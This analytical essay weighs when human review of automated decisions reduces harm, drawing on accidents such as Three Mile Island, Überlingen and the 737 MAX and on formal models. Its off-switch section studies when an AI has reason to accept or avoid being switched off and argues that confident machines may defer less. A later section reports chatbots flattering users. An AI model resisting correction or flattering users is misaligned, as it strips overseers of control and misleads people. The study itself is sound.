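The operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, switched off most of a safety system that was already working. On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure in the cooling system, but then stuck open, letting cooling water pour out. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators mistakenly believed that the valve had closed.

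Emergency pumps started automatically and forced in more water. Within minutes the operators shut down one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the rest. They were watching the pressuriser, a tank whose water level normally shows how full the cooling system is, and their training had stressed the danger of filling it to the top. The level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank. The operators took more than two hours to shut off the leak, and about half of the reactor core melted.

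President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The automatic system had correctly started the cooling, and the operators overrode it. But the stuck valve and the misleading indicator light were also part of the plant's automatic equipment, and without them the operators would not have had a confusing situation to misjudge.

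Engineers could have locked the pumps so that nobody could reduce the flow, but that can be dangerous because emergency pumps sometimes start when nothing is wrong and somebody has to stop them. American regulators instead told operators to keep the pumps running until temperature readings showed that the water was safely below boiling point. Operators could still turn off the pumps, but the rule left them less to work out in a crisis.

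### The missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, ending with "This is not a drill." The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks, traced the alert to an unannounced exercise at the state's emergency agency.

A supervisor had started the exercise at the change of shift by playing a recorded call that included both the word "exercise" and the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer believed the attack was real, selected the live alert from a menu that also contained the test alert, and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. The agency did not require anyone else to agree. It then took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because nobody had prepared a message for a false alarm. Officials had expected a North Korean missile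 to arrive in about 20 minutes, so the correction took longer than a real attack would have.

An alert system wired directly to military sensors would not have mistaken a recorded call for an attack, but it would have sent any false alarm from those sensors to more than a million people, with no one like Stanislav Petrov to question it first. Hawaii responded by requiring a second person to approve each alert. The confirmation box had been a poor substitute because the person who had to answer it was the only one in the building who already believed the attack was real.

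### Watching a machine that is usually right

People are also bad at watching for rare events. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. In his best-known experiment, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and pressed a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour.

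Automation adds a second problem, called automation bias. People who expect a machine to raise the alarm look less carefully themselves, and they also follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students who monitored a simulated flight. All the students could see the instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, while those without it missed about 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong advice when the instruments contradicted it.

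Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both novice and experienced readers.

In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians likewise gave up 17 of 48 right answers after a language model showed them a wrong one. Full automation would not have avoided any of those 17 errors, since the wrong answer came from the machine. Automation bias makes human review less useful than it appears. In the formula from the previous section, it reduces $r$, the share of the machine's errors that a person corrects. In the extreme case, the person approves everything, and the decisions are the same as under full automation,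 but there is also a reviewer's salary to pay.

The danger is that others rely on a human check that isn't happening. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers were free to ignore its ratings but frequently followed them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that where staff rely heavily on such a tool, organisations design their safeguards as if the tool were making the decisions itself.

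### Errors that belong to an organisation

Controllers at the neighbouring German control centre in Karlsruhe got an automatic warning more than two minutes before the Überlingen collision. They tried to ring Zurich eleven times, but technicians had disconnected the direct lines for planned work. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach. That controller was alone in Zurich because a colleague had gone to rest, a habit that managers had tolerated for years. An alarm sounded in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before the collision, but none of the staff there heard it.

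TCAS gave its instructions directly to the cockpits, so it avoided all these delays. Organisations can also take months to act, and machines help less with that. In January 2001, a Japan Airlines crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb, and narrowly missed another airliner. The last-second dive seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators sent ICAO their recommendations on obeying TCAS about a year and a half later, a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

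Fear of blame can stop people from using their formal authority. EDPS points out that operators may hesitate to override a system in case it later proves right. An operator who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the machine, but must answer alone for rejecting a correct one. Full automation removes this incentive, along with any good overrides a braver person would have made.

Bad news also tends not to reach senior decision-makers. On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* flew in January 1986, engineers at the company that built its booster rockets advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, because cold could stop the rubber seals from working. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. A presidential commission later found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the original recommendation. The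 shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

A launch computer with a temperature limit for the seals would have halted the countdown even if the delay was embarrassing. But someone would have had to enter the limit, and the managers who withdrew the engineers' advice would have influenced what it was.

The accident at Three Mile Island had a similar history. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio faced the same kind of stuck valve and also cut back the emergency pumps, but their reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at the company that had supplied both reactors later wrote a memo urging colleagues to tell operators to leave the pumps on. More than a year later, the advice had still not reached Three Mile Island, and an automated control system could not have acted on it either unless someone had passed it on.

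### The people who design and maintain the machine

Automation often moves human error to an earlier stage, when people choose the design, data and settings. Boeing's 737 MAX is the standard example. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to lift the nose in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but Boeing designed MCAS to rely on only one at a time.

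Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In each, a false reading from one sensor caused MCAS, a part of the flight-control software, to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) attributes the crashes partly to overreliance on automation. That description fits Boeing better than the crews, who fought the system until impact. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and stop a malfunction in software that its manuals did not describe. Automating the aircraft further without changing MCAS would have removed the pilots' only chance of saving it.

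Data can introduce errors into a system just as easily. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, which were inconsistent between teachers. The algorithm relied largely on each school's past results, so it held students to the record of earlier pupils. About 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

Protective machines also work only when they are switched on. On the night of the Überlingen collision, maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alert on the Zurich controller's screen, and the memo announcing the work did not state this explicitly. EUROCONTROL's compliance study found that an average of 122 flights a day in the busiest part of European airspace flew with TCAS out of service. Fourteen aircraft flew without it for two weeks, although the German accident report gives a limit of ten days.

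TCAS gave the correct instructions at Überlingen, but even it handled noncompliance poorly because its designers had assumed that pilots would comply. When an aircraft moves against its instruction, the system can sometimes reverse the instructions to both crews, but the version in use did not do so in this situation. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have reversed them in time to prevent the collision, if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new instruction. The software did not include this modification until a new version in 2008.

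### Repairs that nobody counts

The 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018 had nearly crashed the evening before, when its MCAS software pushed the nose down in the same way. A different crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that MCAS used, adjusted the aircraft by hand and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report left out the stall warning that had sounded for most of the flight and how they had regained control. Mechanics therefore lacked the most revealing facts about the fault, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

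Accident files make people look worse than they are because they contain the cases people failed to rescue, not the ones they rescued. Suppose that 1,000 equipment faults would each destroy an aircraft if nobody intervened, and that crews deal with 990 of them. Investigators study the ten crashes and find a pilot's mistake in eight. They could truthfully report that human error contributed to 80 percent of accidents, but an airline that removed its pilots because of that finding would have 1,000 crashes instead of ten.

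The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Machines correct many human mistakes, and these corrections are undercounted too. When the collision-avoidance system TCAS separates two aircraft after a controller's mistake, there is no accident to investigate. A fair comparison would need records of how often people and machines correct each other's mistakes, which organisations keep much less carefully than accident records.

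### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why people so often perform badly in these rescues. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to replace them. The designer's own mistakes become a new source of failures. The operator also keeps the tasks that were too difficult to automate, so automation removes the easy parts of the job and can leave the person with the hardest ones.

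When a process is automated, people are left mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Mackworth found that people can't watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens. Taking over is difficult because skill fades without practice, and because someone who hasn't been controlling a process has to work out what state it is in before they can act. The operators at Three Mile Island had minutes to work out the state of the plant, and they misread it for hours.

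Bainbridge saw a further problem when a machine decides faster than a person, or by a better method. The operator is supposed to check the machine's decisions, but could only do so by making them again, more slowly and less well. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, and so will accept a wrong answer that looks right, as did a third of the physicians who had known the right answer.

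A more reliable machine can have a less capable operator, because more time passes between failures. The operator may also never have done the work without the machine. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need human intervention least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Her argument does not settle whether designers should use more automation or less. Airbus has largely automated the TCAS manoeuvre, which removes many of the weak and late responses that EUROCONTROL measured. Crews must still be able to fly it manually when the automatic mode is missing or broken, and they have five seconds to start. The training programmes that Airbus cites recommend practising the manoeuvre at least once every three years.

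## When does a less accurate arrangement do less harm?

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, whether a satellite makes an unnecessary avoidance maneuver or a country starts an unnecessary war. A human check that adds more errors than it removes can therefore still reduce harm, if the errors it removes are sufficiently worse than the ones it adds.

Suppose a machine watches for some danger and proposes action when it detects one, and a person must approve each proposal. Let

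- $p$ be the share of cases that really warrant action,
- $s$ the share of those cases in which the machine raises the alarm, and $f$ the share of all other cases in which it raises a false one,
- $a$ the share of true alarms that the person approves, and $b$ the share of false alarms that the person approves,
- $L_w$ the loss from a wrongful action, and $L_m$ the loss from a miss,
- $C$ the cost of review and delay, averaged over all cases.

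If the machine acts alone, false alarms cause wrongful actions in a share $(1-p)f$ of cases. The person stops a fraction $1-b$ of them. But the person also stops a fraction $1-a$ of the true alarms, which make up a share $ps$ of cases, and each of these becomes a miss. So the check pays when

$$(1-p)f(1-b)L_w > ps(1-a)L_m + C.$$

Cases without an alarm don't affect the condition, because the person never sees them. If the two losses are equal and review adds no loss of its own, the condition is that the person removes more errors than they add. Most of the accuracy experiments measured whether this happens.

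### A million cases

Suppose a machine catches 99 percent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in one of every thousand harmless cases ($s=0.99$, $f=0.001$), and one case in a hundred warrants action ($p=0.01$). In a million cases, it raises 9,900 true alarms and 990 false ones. A careful reviewer approves 90 percent of the true alarms and 10 percent of the false ones ($a=0.9$, $b=0.1$). A rubber-stamping reviewer approves 99 percent and 80 percent, respectively. Both reviewers work instantly and for free ($C=0$).

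| | Wrongful actions | Misses | Errors as a share of cases | Loss per case if $L_w=100$, $L_m=1$ | Loss per case if $L_w=1$, $L_m=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 990 | 100 | 0.109% | 0.0991 | 0.0110 |
| With careful reviewer | 99 | 1,090 | 0.119% | 0.0110 | 0.1091 |
| With rubber-stamping reviewer | 792 | 199 | 0.099% | 0.0794 | 0.0207 |

The careful reviewer prevents 891 wrongful actions but causes 990 misses, a net increase of 99 errors. The expected loss still falls by almost nine-tenths if a wrongful action is a hundred times as bad as a miss, but it becomes ten times larger if a miss is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful action.

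A manager who chose by accuracy would keep the rubber-stamping reviewer, whose arrangement is the most accurate of the three. When wrongful actions are the more harmful errors, though, that choice leads to seven times the loss there would be with the careful reviewer.

With $L_w=100$ and $L_m=1$, the careful reviewer reduces losses by 0.088 per case but examines only about 11 cases in a thousand. Review would therefore remain worthwhile even if each review added a loss up to eight times that of a miss.

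Other things being equal, a check on acting is more likely to reduce harm when the danger is rare, because nearly every alarm is then false. If only one case in 10,000 warrants action, there are about ten false alarms for each true one, and the careful check reduces harm overall unless a miss is more than 90 times as bad as a wrongful action.

A serious objection to using the inequality as an argument for people is that an engineer can also reduce wrongful actions by making the machine stricter, as SpaceX could by raising the risk at which its satellites dodge. If a stricter setting removed 90 percent of the false alarms and 10 percent of the true ones, it would match the careful reviewer's results and save the reviewer's salary. The reviewer is worth keeping only if they can separate true from false alarms that the machine can't distinguish, which takes information or understanding the machine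 lacks. Stanislav Petrov had such information because radar operators had told him they could see no missiles.

### Adding more approvers

An organisation can also ask several people to evaluate the same proposal. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two extreme ways of arranging them. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In what they call a polyarchy, any evaluator can approve a project alone, so the second may approve a project that the first rejected. If each of two evaluators independently approves a share $q$ of some kind of project, the hierarchy approves $q^2$ and the polyarchy approves $1-(1-q)^2$.

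In a hierarchy, where both reviewers must approve, two careful reviewers would approve 81 percent of true alarms and only 1 percent of false ones. In a polyarchy, where either can approve alone, they would approve 99 percent of true alarms and 19 percent of false ones. A hierarchy suits decisions where wrongful action is the main danger, such as a missile launch that needs two officers' keys. A polyarchy suits decisions where failing to act is the main danger, such as sounding a fire alarm, which anyone in the building can do.

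Adding approvers in series eventually raises the expected loss, even if they cost nothing. In the example above, with wrongful actions a hundred times as bad as misses, one careful approver brings the expected loss to 0.0110, a second to 0.0030 and a third to 0.0029. A fourth raises it to 0.0035, because there are hardly any false alarms left to stop and each approver still blocks a tenth of the true alarms.

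Sah and Stiglitz later added the cost of each evaluation, along with committees, which act when enough members agree, in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). A committee of three careful reviewers that decides by majority approves 97.2 percent of true alarms and 2.8 percent of false ones. It does better than one reviewer on both counts, but it takes three people's time, which raises $C$.

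These figures all assume that the reviewers err independently. If the second approver trusts the first, two approvals in series protect no better than one. The second approver that Hawaii now requires for missile alerts would not stop a false alert if both approvers misunderstood a recorded call in the same way.

### A thousand sites and one model

Independence matters more as the number of decisions grows. Suppose 1,000 hospitals must each decide how to run their backup power during a storm. If people decide independently and each errs 1 percent of the time, about ten hospitals fail in a typical storm, and more than thirty fail in fewer than one storm in ten million.

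If one shared model decides for all 1,000 hospitals instead, and it errs half a percent of the time, the average falls to five failures per storm, but all the hospitals can now fail together. In the extreme case, where the model is either right everywhere or wrong everywhere, no hospital fails in 199 storms out of 200, and every hospital fails in the other one.

For $n$ sites that each fail with probability $q$, the variance of the number of failures is

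$$nq(1-q)\,[1+(n-1)\rho],$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between failures at any two sites. It is 0 for the independent people and 1 for the shared model in the extreme case. The variance is about 10 for the people and about 5,000 for the model.

Whether this matters depends on how the damage grows with the number of failures. If each failure does the same harm, the shared model does half the expected damage. But neighbouring hospitals can take in the patients if ten hospitals fail, but not if a thousand do. If the damage grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected damage is about 110 for the people and 5,000 for the model.

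Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan made a similar argument in 2021 about institutions that adopt the same scoring rule, for example to choose among applicants. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared rule can look best to each institution and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would. Likewise, a hospital that compares its own 1 percent error rate with the model's 0.5 percent has no reason to refuse the model.

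### When people take the same advice

One objection is that people don't err independently either. They have the same training, read the same manuals and increasingly consult the same few AI models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. The participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot tended to flatter them and mostly gave arguments for their own view, but the conversations still brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the paper had predicted that the advice would push these people further apart.

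People can agree without sharing an error, and in the tasks with a correct answer the advice made people more accurate. But wrong advice misleads everyone who takes it. In a health service that used one language model everywhere, the physicians who abandoned right answers about skin conditions after seeing a model's wrong ones would have done so on the same kinds of patient.

Even a weak correlation has a large effect across 1,000 sites. With $\rho=0.1$, the variance for the 1,000 people rises from about 10 to about 1,000, and the expected damage in the hospital example rises from 110 to about 1,100. With $\rho=0.3$, the expected damage reaches about 3,100. The people still do less damage than the shared model at that correlation, but their advantage shrinks from a factor of 45 to less than 2.

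Switching some sites to a different company's model may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded) to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people.

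Part of that 0.77 comes from how Spiro measures error. He subtracts the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast, so a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster err in the same direction, even if they work independently. The comparison is even rougher because the human range comes from a different study. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline for independence and on which models and questions a researcher picks.

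Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had started making the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and found none. But the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters also came from a website whose users were considerably more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

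Machines can also provide variety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* points out that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so an engineer could give different models to different sites. The danger of correlated errors is a good argument against using one model everywhere, but it supports keeping people only where they think independently and where nobody can find machines that are as accurate and as varied.

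### Waiting before an irreversible act

Human approval also takes time, which the inequality counts only as a disadvantage, but delay can be useful. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. They showed that the usual comparison of the average benefits of developing and preserving is biased towards development if the decision-maker will learn more later, because preserving the area keeps both options open. Economists call the value of the information gained by waiting *quasi-option value*.

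OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government can keep or turn into farmland. Suppose, with invented numbers, that farmland yields 60 in each of two periods, or 120 in total. The forest yields 20 in the first period and, in the second, 160 if its plants prove valuable or 20 if they don't, with equal probability. Keeping the forest for both periods yields 110 on average, so clearing it appears better.

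But suppose the government will know what the plants are worth by the second period. It can keep the forest for now, keep it again if the answer is 160, and otherwise clear it and earn 60. On average, this plan is worth

$$20 + \tfrac{1}{2}(160) + \tfrac{1}{2}(60) = 130,$$

which is 10 more than clearing the forest at once. If the government will learn nothing in the meantime, waiting is worth only 110 and it should clear the forest immediately.

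The result therefore depends on whether and how one learns. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish information that arrives through waiting or separate research from information that only the act itself can produce. An oil company often has to drill a test well to find out whether there is oil, and the possibility of learning then favours some drilling. They also stress that an irreversible act can still be right if its immediate benefits are large enough.

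The original model also simplifies by assuming that benefits are proportional to the amount of land developed, so the best choice is always to develop all of the land or none of it. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, still called it an unresolved question how far the result holds for other kinds of benefit.

Waiting may also have irreversible effects. OECD gives the example of postponing cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. This avoids unrecoverable spending if warming turns out to be mild, but allows irreversible warming if it turns out to be severe. The calculation has to include both losses, and it may favour acting sooner.

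The value of waiting for human approval depends mainly on what anyone can learn during the delay. A person who takes five minutes to approve a satellite's move to avoid a collision, using the same orbital data as the computer, usually learns nothing new. The same delay is much more useful at a missile-warning station, because radar may confirm or contradict the satellites' warning, but a machine can wait for the radar too. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports building in a delay, but it favours a person only when the person can learn something in that time that the machine could not.

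### The off-switch game

A human check also has to stay in place, and a sufficiently capable machine might find a way around it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when such a machine would have a reason to leave the check alone. In their game, a robot's only goal is to benefit a human, but it is uncertain what the human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and give the human a chance to switch the robot off.

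Let $U$ be the action's value to the human, with 0 for switching off, and let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. The robot's gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the human always judges correctly, deferring to the human is worth 8 on average, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, the robot never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

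Human error weakens this result. If the human makes the wrong choice a share $e$ of the time, deferring is worth $8-12e$, so the robot should defer only if the human errs less than a third of the time. If the robot's estimated chance of harm is only 2 percent, it should defer only if the human errs less than about 4 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

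They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(\text{correction}).$$

A correction here means that the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is the benefit from these corrections not being random. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's real value. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the corrections came at random.

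This is much the same trade-off as in the inequality for a human check, applied to whether a machine should accept correction. It suggests that as machines become more accurate and confident, even those with good goals will have less reason to accept correction from people who have not improved. Designers could make a machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but it would then do less useful work. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

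The model of human error may underestimate how often people make mistakes when the stakes are high. In the model, mistakes become rapidly rarer as the stakes rise, but the operators at Three Mile Island kept making them for hours with a reactor core at stake.

Later work varies the assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) has the robot learn the human's preferences from past choices, such as which of two risottos the human liked better. The robot again leaves the switch alone only if it remains uncertain about what the human wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the robot information that the human does not have. The best play for both then sometimes has the robot avoid being switched off, even though the human is perfectly rational. Surprisingly, letting the two exchange a limited amount of information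 can make the robot defer less. These results matter more in practice than the original one, since people usually hand decisions to machines that can process more information than they can.

In all these games, the robot is trying to benefit the human, so the results don't show that a machine that is certain of the wrong goal would be safe.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) ask when a machine should decide alone. Their answer depends mostly on how people use its advice. In their model, a person and an AI each average some pieces of evidence from a common pool. The overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

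People often treat the AI's advice as if it were independent of what they already know, a mistake called *correlation neglect*. A person who understood the overlap between the advice and their own knowledge would use only what was new in the advice. They would always do at least as well as the AI alone, so full automation would never be the best arrangement.

An example from the paper shows how much a doctor can overestimate the chance of disease by neglecting overlap with an AI's evidence. A disease affects one patient in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy patients. If either flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5 percent. If both do, using separate evidence, it is 83.1 percent. But if both looked at the same X-ray in the same way, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5 percent. A doctor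 who neglects the overlap will believe it is 83.1 percent.

Amin and colleagues measure the quality of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, $\tau_H$ that of the person's evidence and $\tau_A$ that of the AI's. With $T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{AI alone: } \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A} \qquad\qquad \text{person with AI: } \frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}.$$

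The term with $\lambda$ is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the two errors shows that the AI does better alone than with the person when

$$2\lambda\tau_A(\tau_0+\tau_A) > \tau_H T.$$

Unless the overlap is zero, the left side eventually exceeds the right as the AI's precision grows, so above some threshold of precision the AI does better without the person.

When $\tau_0=\tau_H=1$ and the person already has a fifth of the AI's evidence, the AI must be about 3.1 times as precise as the person before full automation is best. If the person has half of it, 1.4 times is enough. If the person has more than three-quarters, full automation is best as soon as the AI is more precise than the person, because a person who sees the AI's advice then always does worse than the better of the two would alone.

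Training people to recognise what is new in the AI's advice would raise the threshold, as would an AI that reported only what the person had missed. The model is therefore a reason to improve the partnership before abolishing it. Amin and colleagues add that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, automation will eventually outperform the partnership.

The claim that automation is never best when the person reasons perfectly holds only because the model treats the person's time as free. If the person has to be paid or delays the decision, someone who contributes almost nothing new is no longer worth keeping, however well they reason. The model also uses squared error, which treats mistakes in either direction as equally bad, so it can't show when a less accurate person is worth keeping because they prevent the worse kind of mistake. An organisation would need to calculate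 both what the person adds to the AI's evidence and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Estimating the numbers when disasters are rare

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes a formula for choosing how much to automate. It multiplies the probability that a system fails, the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. It then adds the costs of automation and oversight, and the best level of automation is the one that minimises the total. That level falls as the possible harm grows.

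Their formula counts only harm from machine failures, so it leaves out the damage a reviewer does by blocking a correct action. It includes the benefit of the check and its cost $C$ but omits $ps(1-a)L_m$, the term for that damage. Where misses are very harmful, using the formula will lead to too much oversight.

Their main example also shows how hard the numbers are to find. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The system lost \$440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah assume that the firm could have lost at most about \$500 million and that a failure had a 90 percent chance of causing harm. They work backwards from the actual loss to a 98 percent probability of failure each time the firm installed software.

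No trading firm could survive long at that rate. The calculation treats the loss on one day as if it were the average loss over all installations. If the true probability of failure had been one in a thousand, the average loss would have been \$450,000 per installation, and the loss on that day in August would have been the same.

Less is known about a missile-warning system. Engineers can estimate $f$, the false alarm rate, because there have been many days without an attack. They have only a handful of incidents from which to estimate $b$, the share of false alarms that people believe. Nobody can observe $s$ or $a$ without real attacks, and officers in a drill may behave differently than they would if they thought missiles were coming. The losses are just as uncertain. The OECD notes that the scale, probability and timing of a climate catastrophe may all be unknown.

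If review is free and a miss is as bad as a wrongful action, then at the careful reviewer's rates the check reduces expected harm whenever fewer than about nine cases in a thousand warrant action. Someone who is sure that real attacks are much rarer than that doesn't need an exact figure. But if a miss is a thousand times as bad as a wrongful action, the limit drops to about nine in a million, and two people who agree on every recorded fact may still disagree about whether to use the reviewer.

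Correlated failures are especially hard to see in advance. Over 100 storms, the thousand hospitals run by independent people would have about 1,000 failures in total. The shared model, which fails everywhere in one storm out of 200, has a 61 percent chance of having no failures in the same 100 storms. An inspector comparing the two records would probably recommend the model.

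## What can people still decide in networks that act in seconds?

Companies and agencies that run satellites, internet services and power grids often publish minute-by-minute accounts of their failures. These accounts show how fast each fault spread and how long people took to understand it, and those two times largely determine what a person could have contributed. People can negotiate with each other if they have five days, but if they have five seconds they can only choose the machine's limits in advance.

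### From emails to automatic dodges

In August 2019, American tracking data showed that Aeolus, a wind-measuring satellite of the European Space Agency (ESA), might collide with one of SpaceX's first Starlink satellites the following Monday. As ESA (2019) recounts, its staff contacted SpaceX on Wednesday and learned within a day that the company did not plan to move its satellite. On Thursday evening, the collision risk passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000. By Sunday it was about 1 in 1,000, and ESA's controllers commanded Aeolus to climb 350 metres. The last of three thruster burns came 44 minutes before the predicted encounter.

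SpaceX had replied when the risk was only about 1 in 50,000. A bug in its paging software then kept the operator from seeing later messages about the rising risk. ESA coped because SpaceX's first reply had made clear which satellite would stay put. Holger Krag, then ESA's head of space safety, said nobody was at fault but called negotiation by email "archaic".

Starlink satellites now plan their own manoeuvres. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, describe how each satellite recalculates its path for the next 48 hours about every ten minutes. It compares the path with a list of nearby objects sent up from the ground. If the risk of a collision is too high, the software changes the path until the risk is low enough, then reports the new plan. The US Space Force updates the list only every eight hours,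 so the list includes objects well away from the planned path, in case the satellite has to move towards them.

Starlink satellites dodge possible collisions so often that there is little alternative to automation. SpaceX reported 207,152 dodges in the half-year to May 2026, up from 148,696 in the previous half-year, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. There were 144,404 in the half-year before that, but de Selding cautions in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had lowered its threshold, which makes comparisons over time difficult. At the latest rate of more than 1,100 dodges a day, if each one required a five-day exchange of emails, more than 5,000 exchanges would be going on at once.

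SpaceX also listed 22 occasions in the latest half-year when a satellite failed to reduce the collision risk as intended. In 19 of them, predictions of the other object's path were late, inaccurate or inconsistent. Five of those 19 involved the same badly tracked object, which had long booms. In the other three, the website that distributes collision warnings was down.

*Stargaze*, SpaceX's description of its tracking system, reports that in late 2025 another company's satellite changed course without warning five hours before it was due to pass a Starlink satellite. The change cut the expected distance between them from about 9,000 metres to about 60 metres. The Starlink satellite responded within an hour of the system detecting the change. SpaceX says that its satellite might not have avoided the other one in time if a person had needed to approve the move.

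Whether that is right depends on what approval involves. Five hours is enough for an operator on duty who only has to accept a plan, but would have been far too short for what happened in 2019. NASA reports that operators still coordinate by calls and emails, and that planning and carrying out a manoeuvre can take several days.

Hejduk and colleagues point out that when fleets are automated separately, two satellites might each dodge and steer into each other, because neither fleet's plans reach the other soon enough. People can prevent this by agreeing in advance which fleet will move. SpaceX and NASA agreed that Starlink satellites would do the dodging, while NASA would publish its satellites' planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and stick to them. In a later test, one of NASA's own small satellites accepted responsibility for handling a close approach to a Starlink satellite and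 moved by itself. The test plan called for people to watch with kill switches and for any seriously dangerous approach to be handled manually.

### Faults that passed the checks

On 4 October 2021, engineers at Facebook ran a command to measure the spare capacity of the network linking the company's data centres. The command instead cut every link (Facebook, 2021). A program that should have blocked dangerous commands had a bug and let this one through.

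The failure then set off a safety feature. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that other computers use to find the company on the internet, and these servers make themselves unreachable if they lose contact with the data centres. That makes sense when one site has a fault, because the others can take its traffic. This time every site lost contact, so all the servers became unreachable, and Facebook was offline for about six hours. The engineers had also lost their remote access and many of their diagnostic tools, so they had to go to the data centres in person, where security measures meant to keep out intruders slowed them down.

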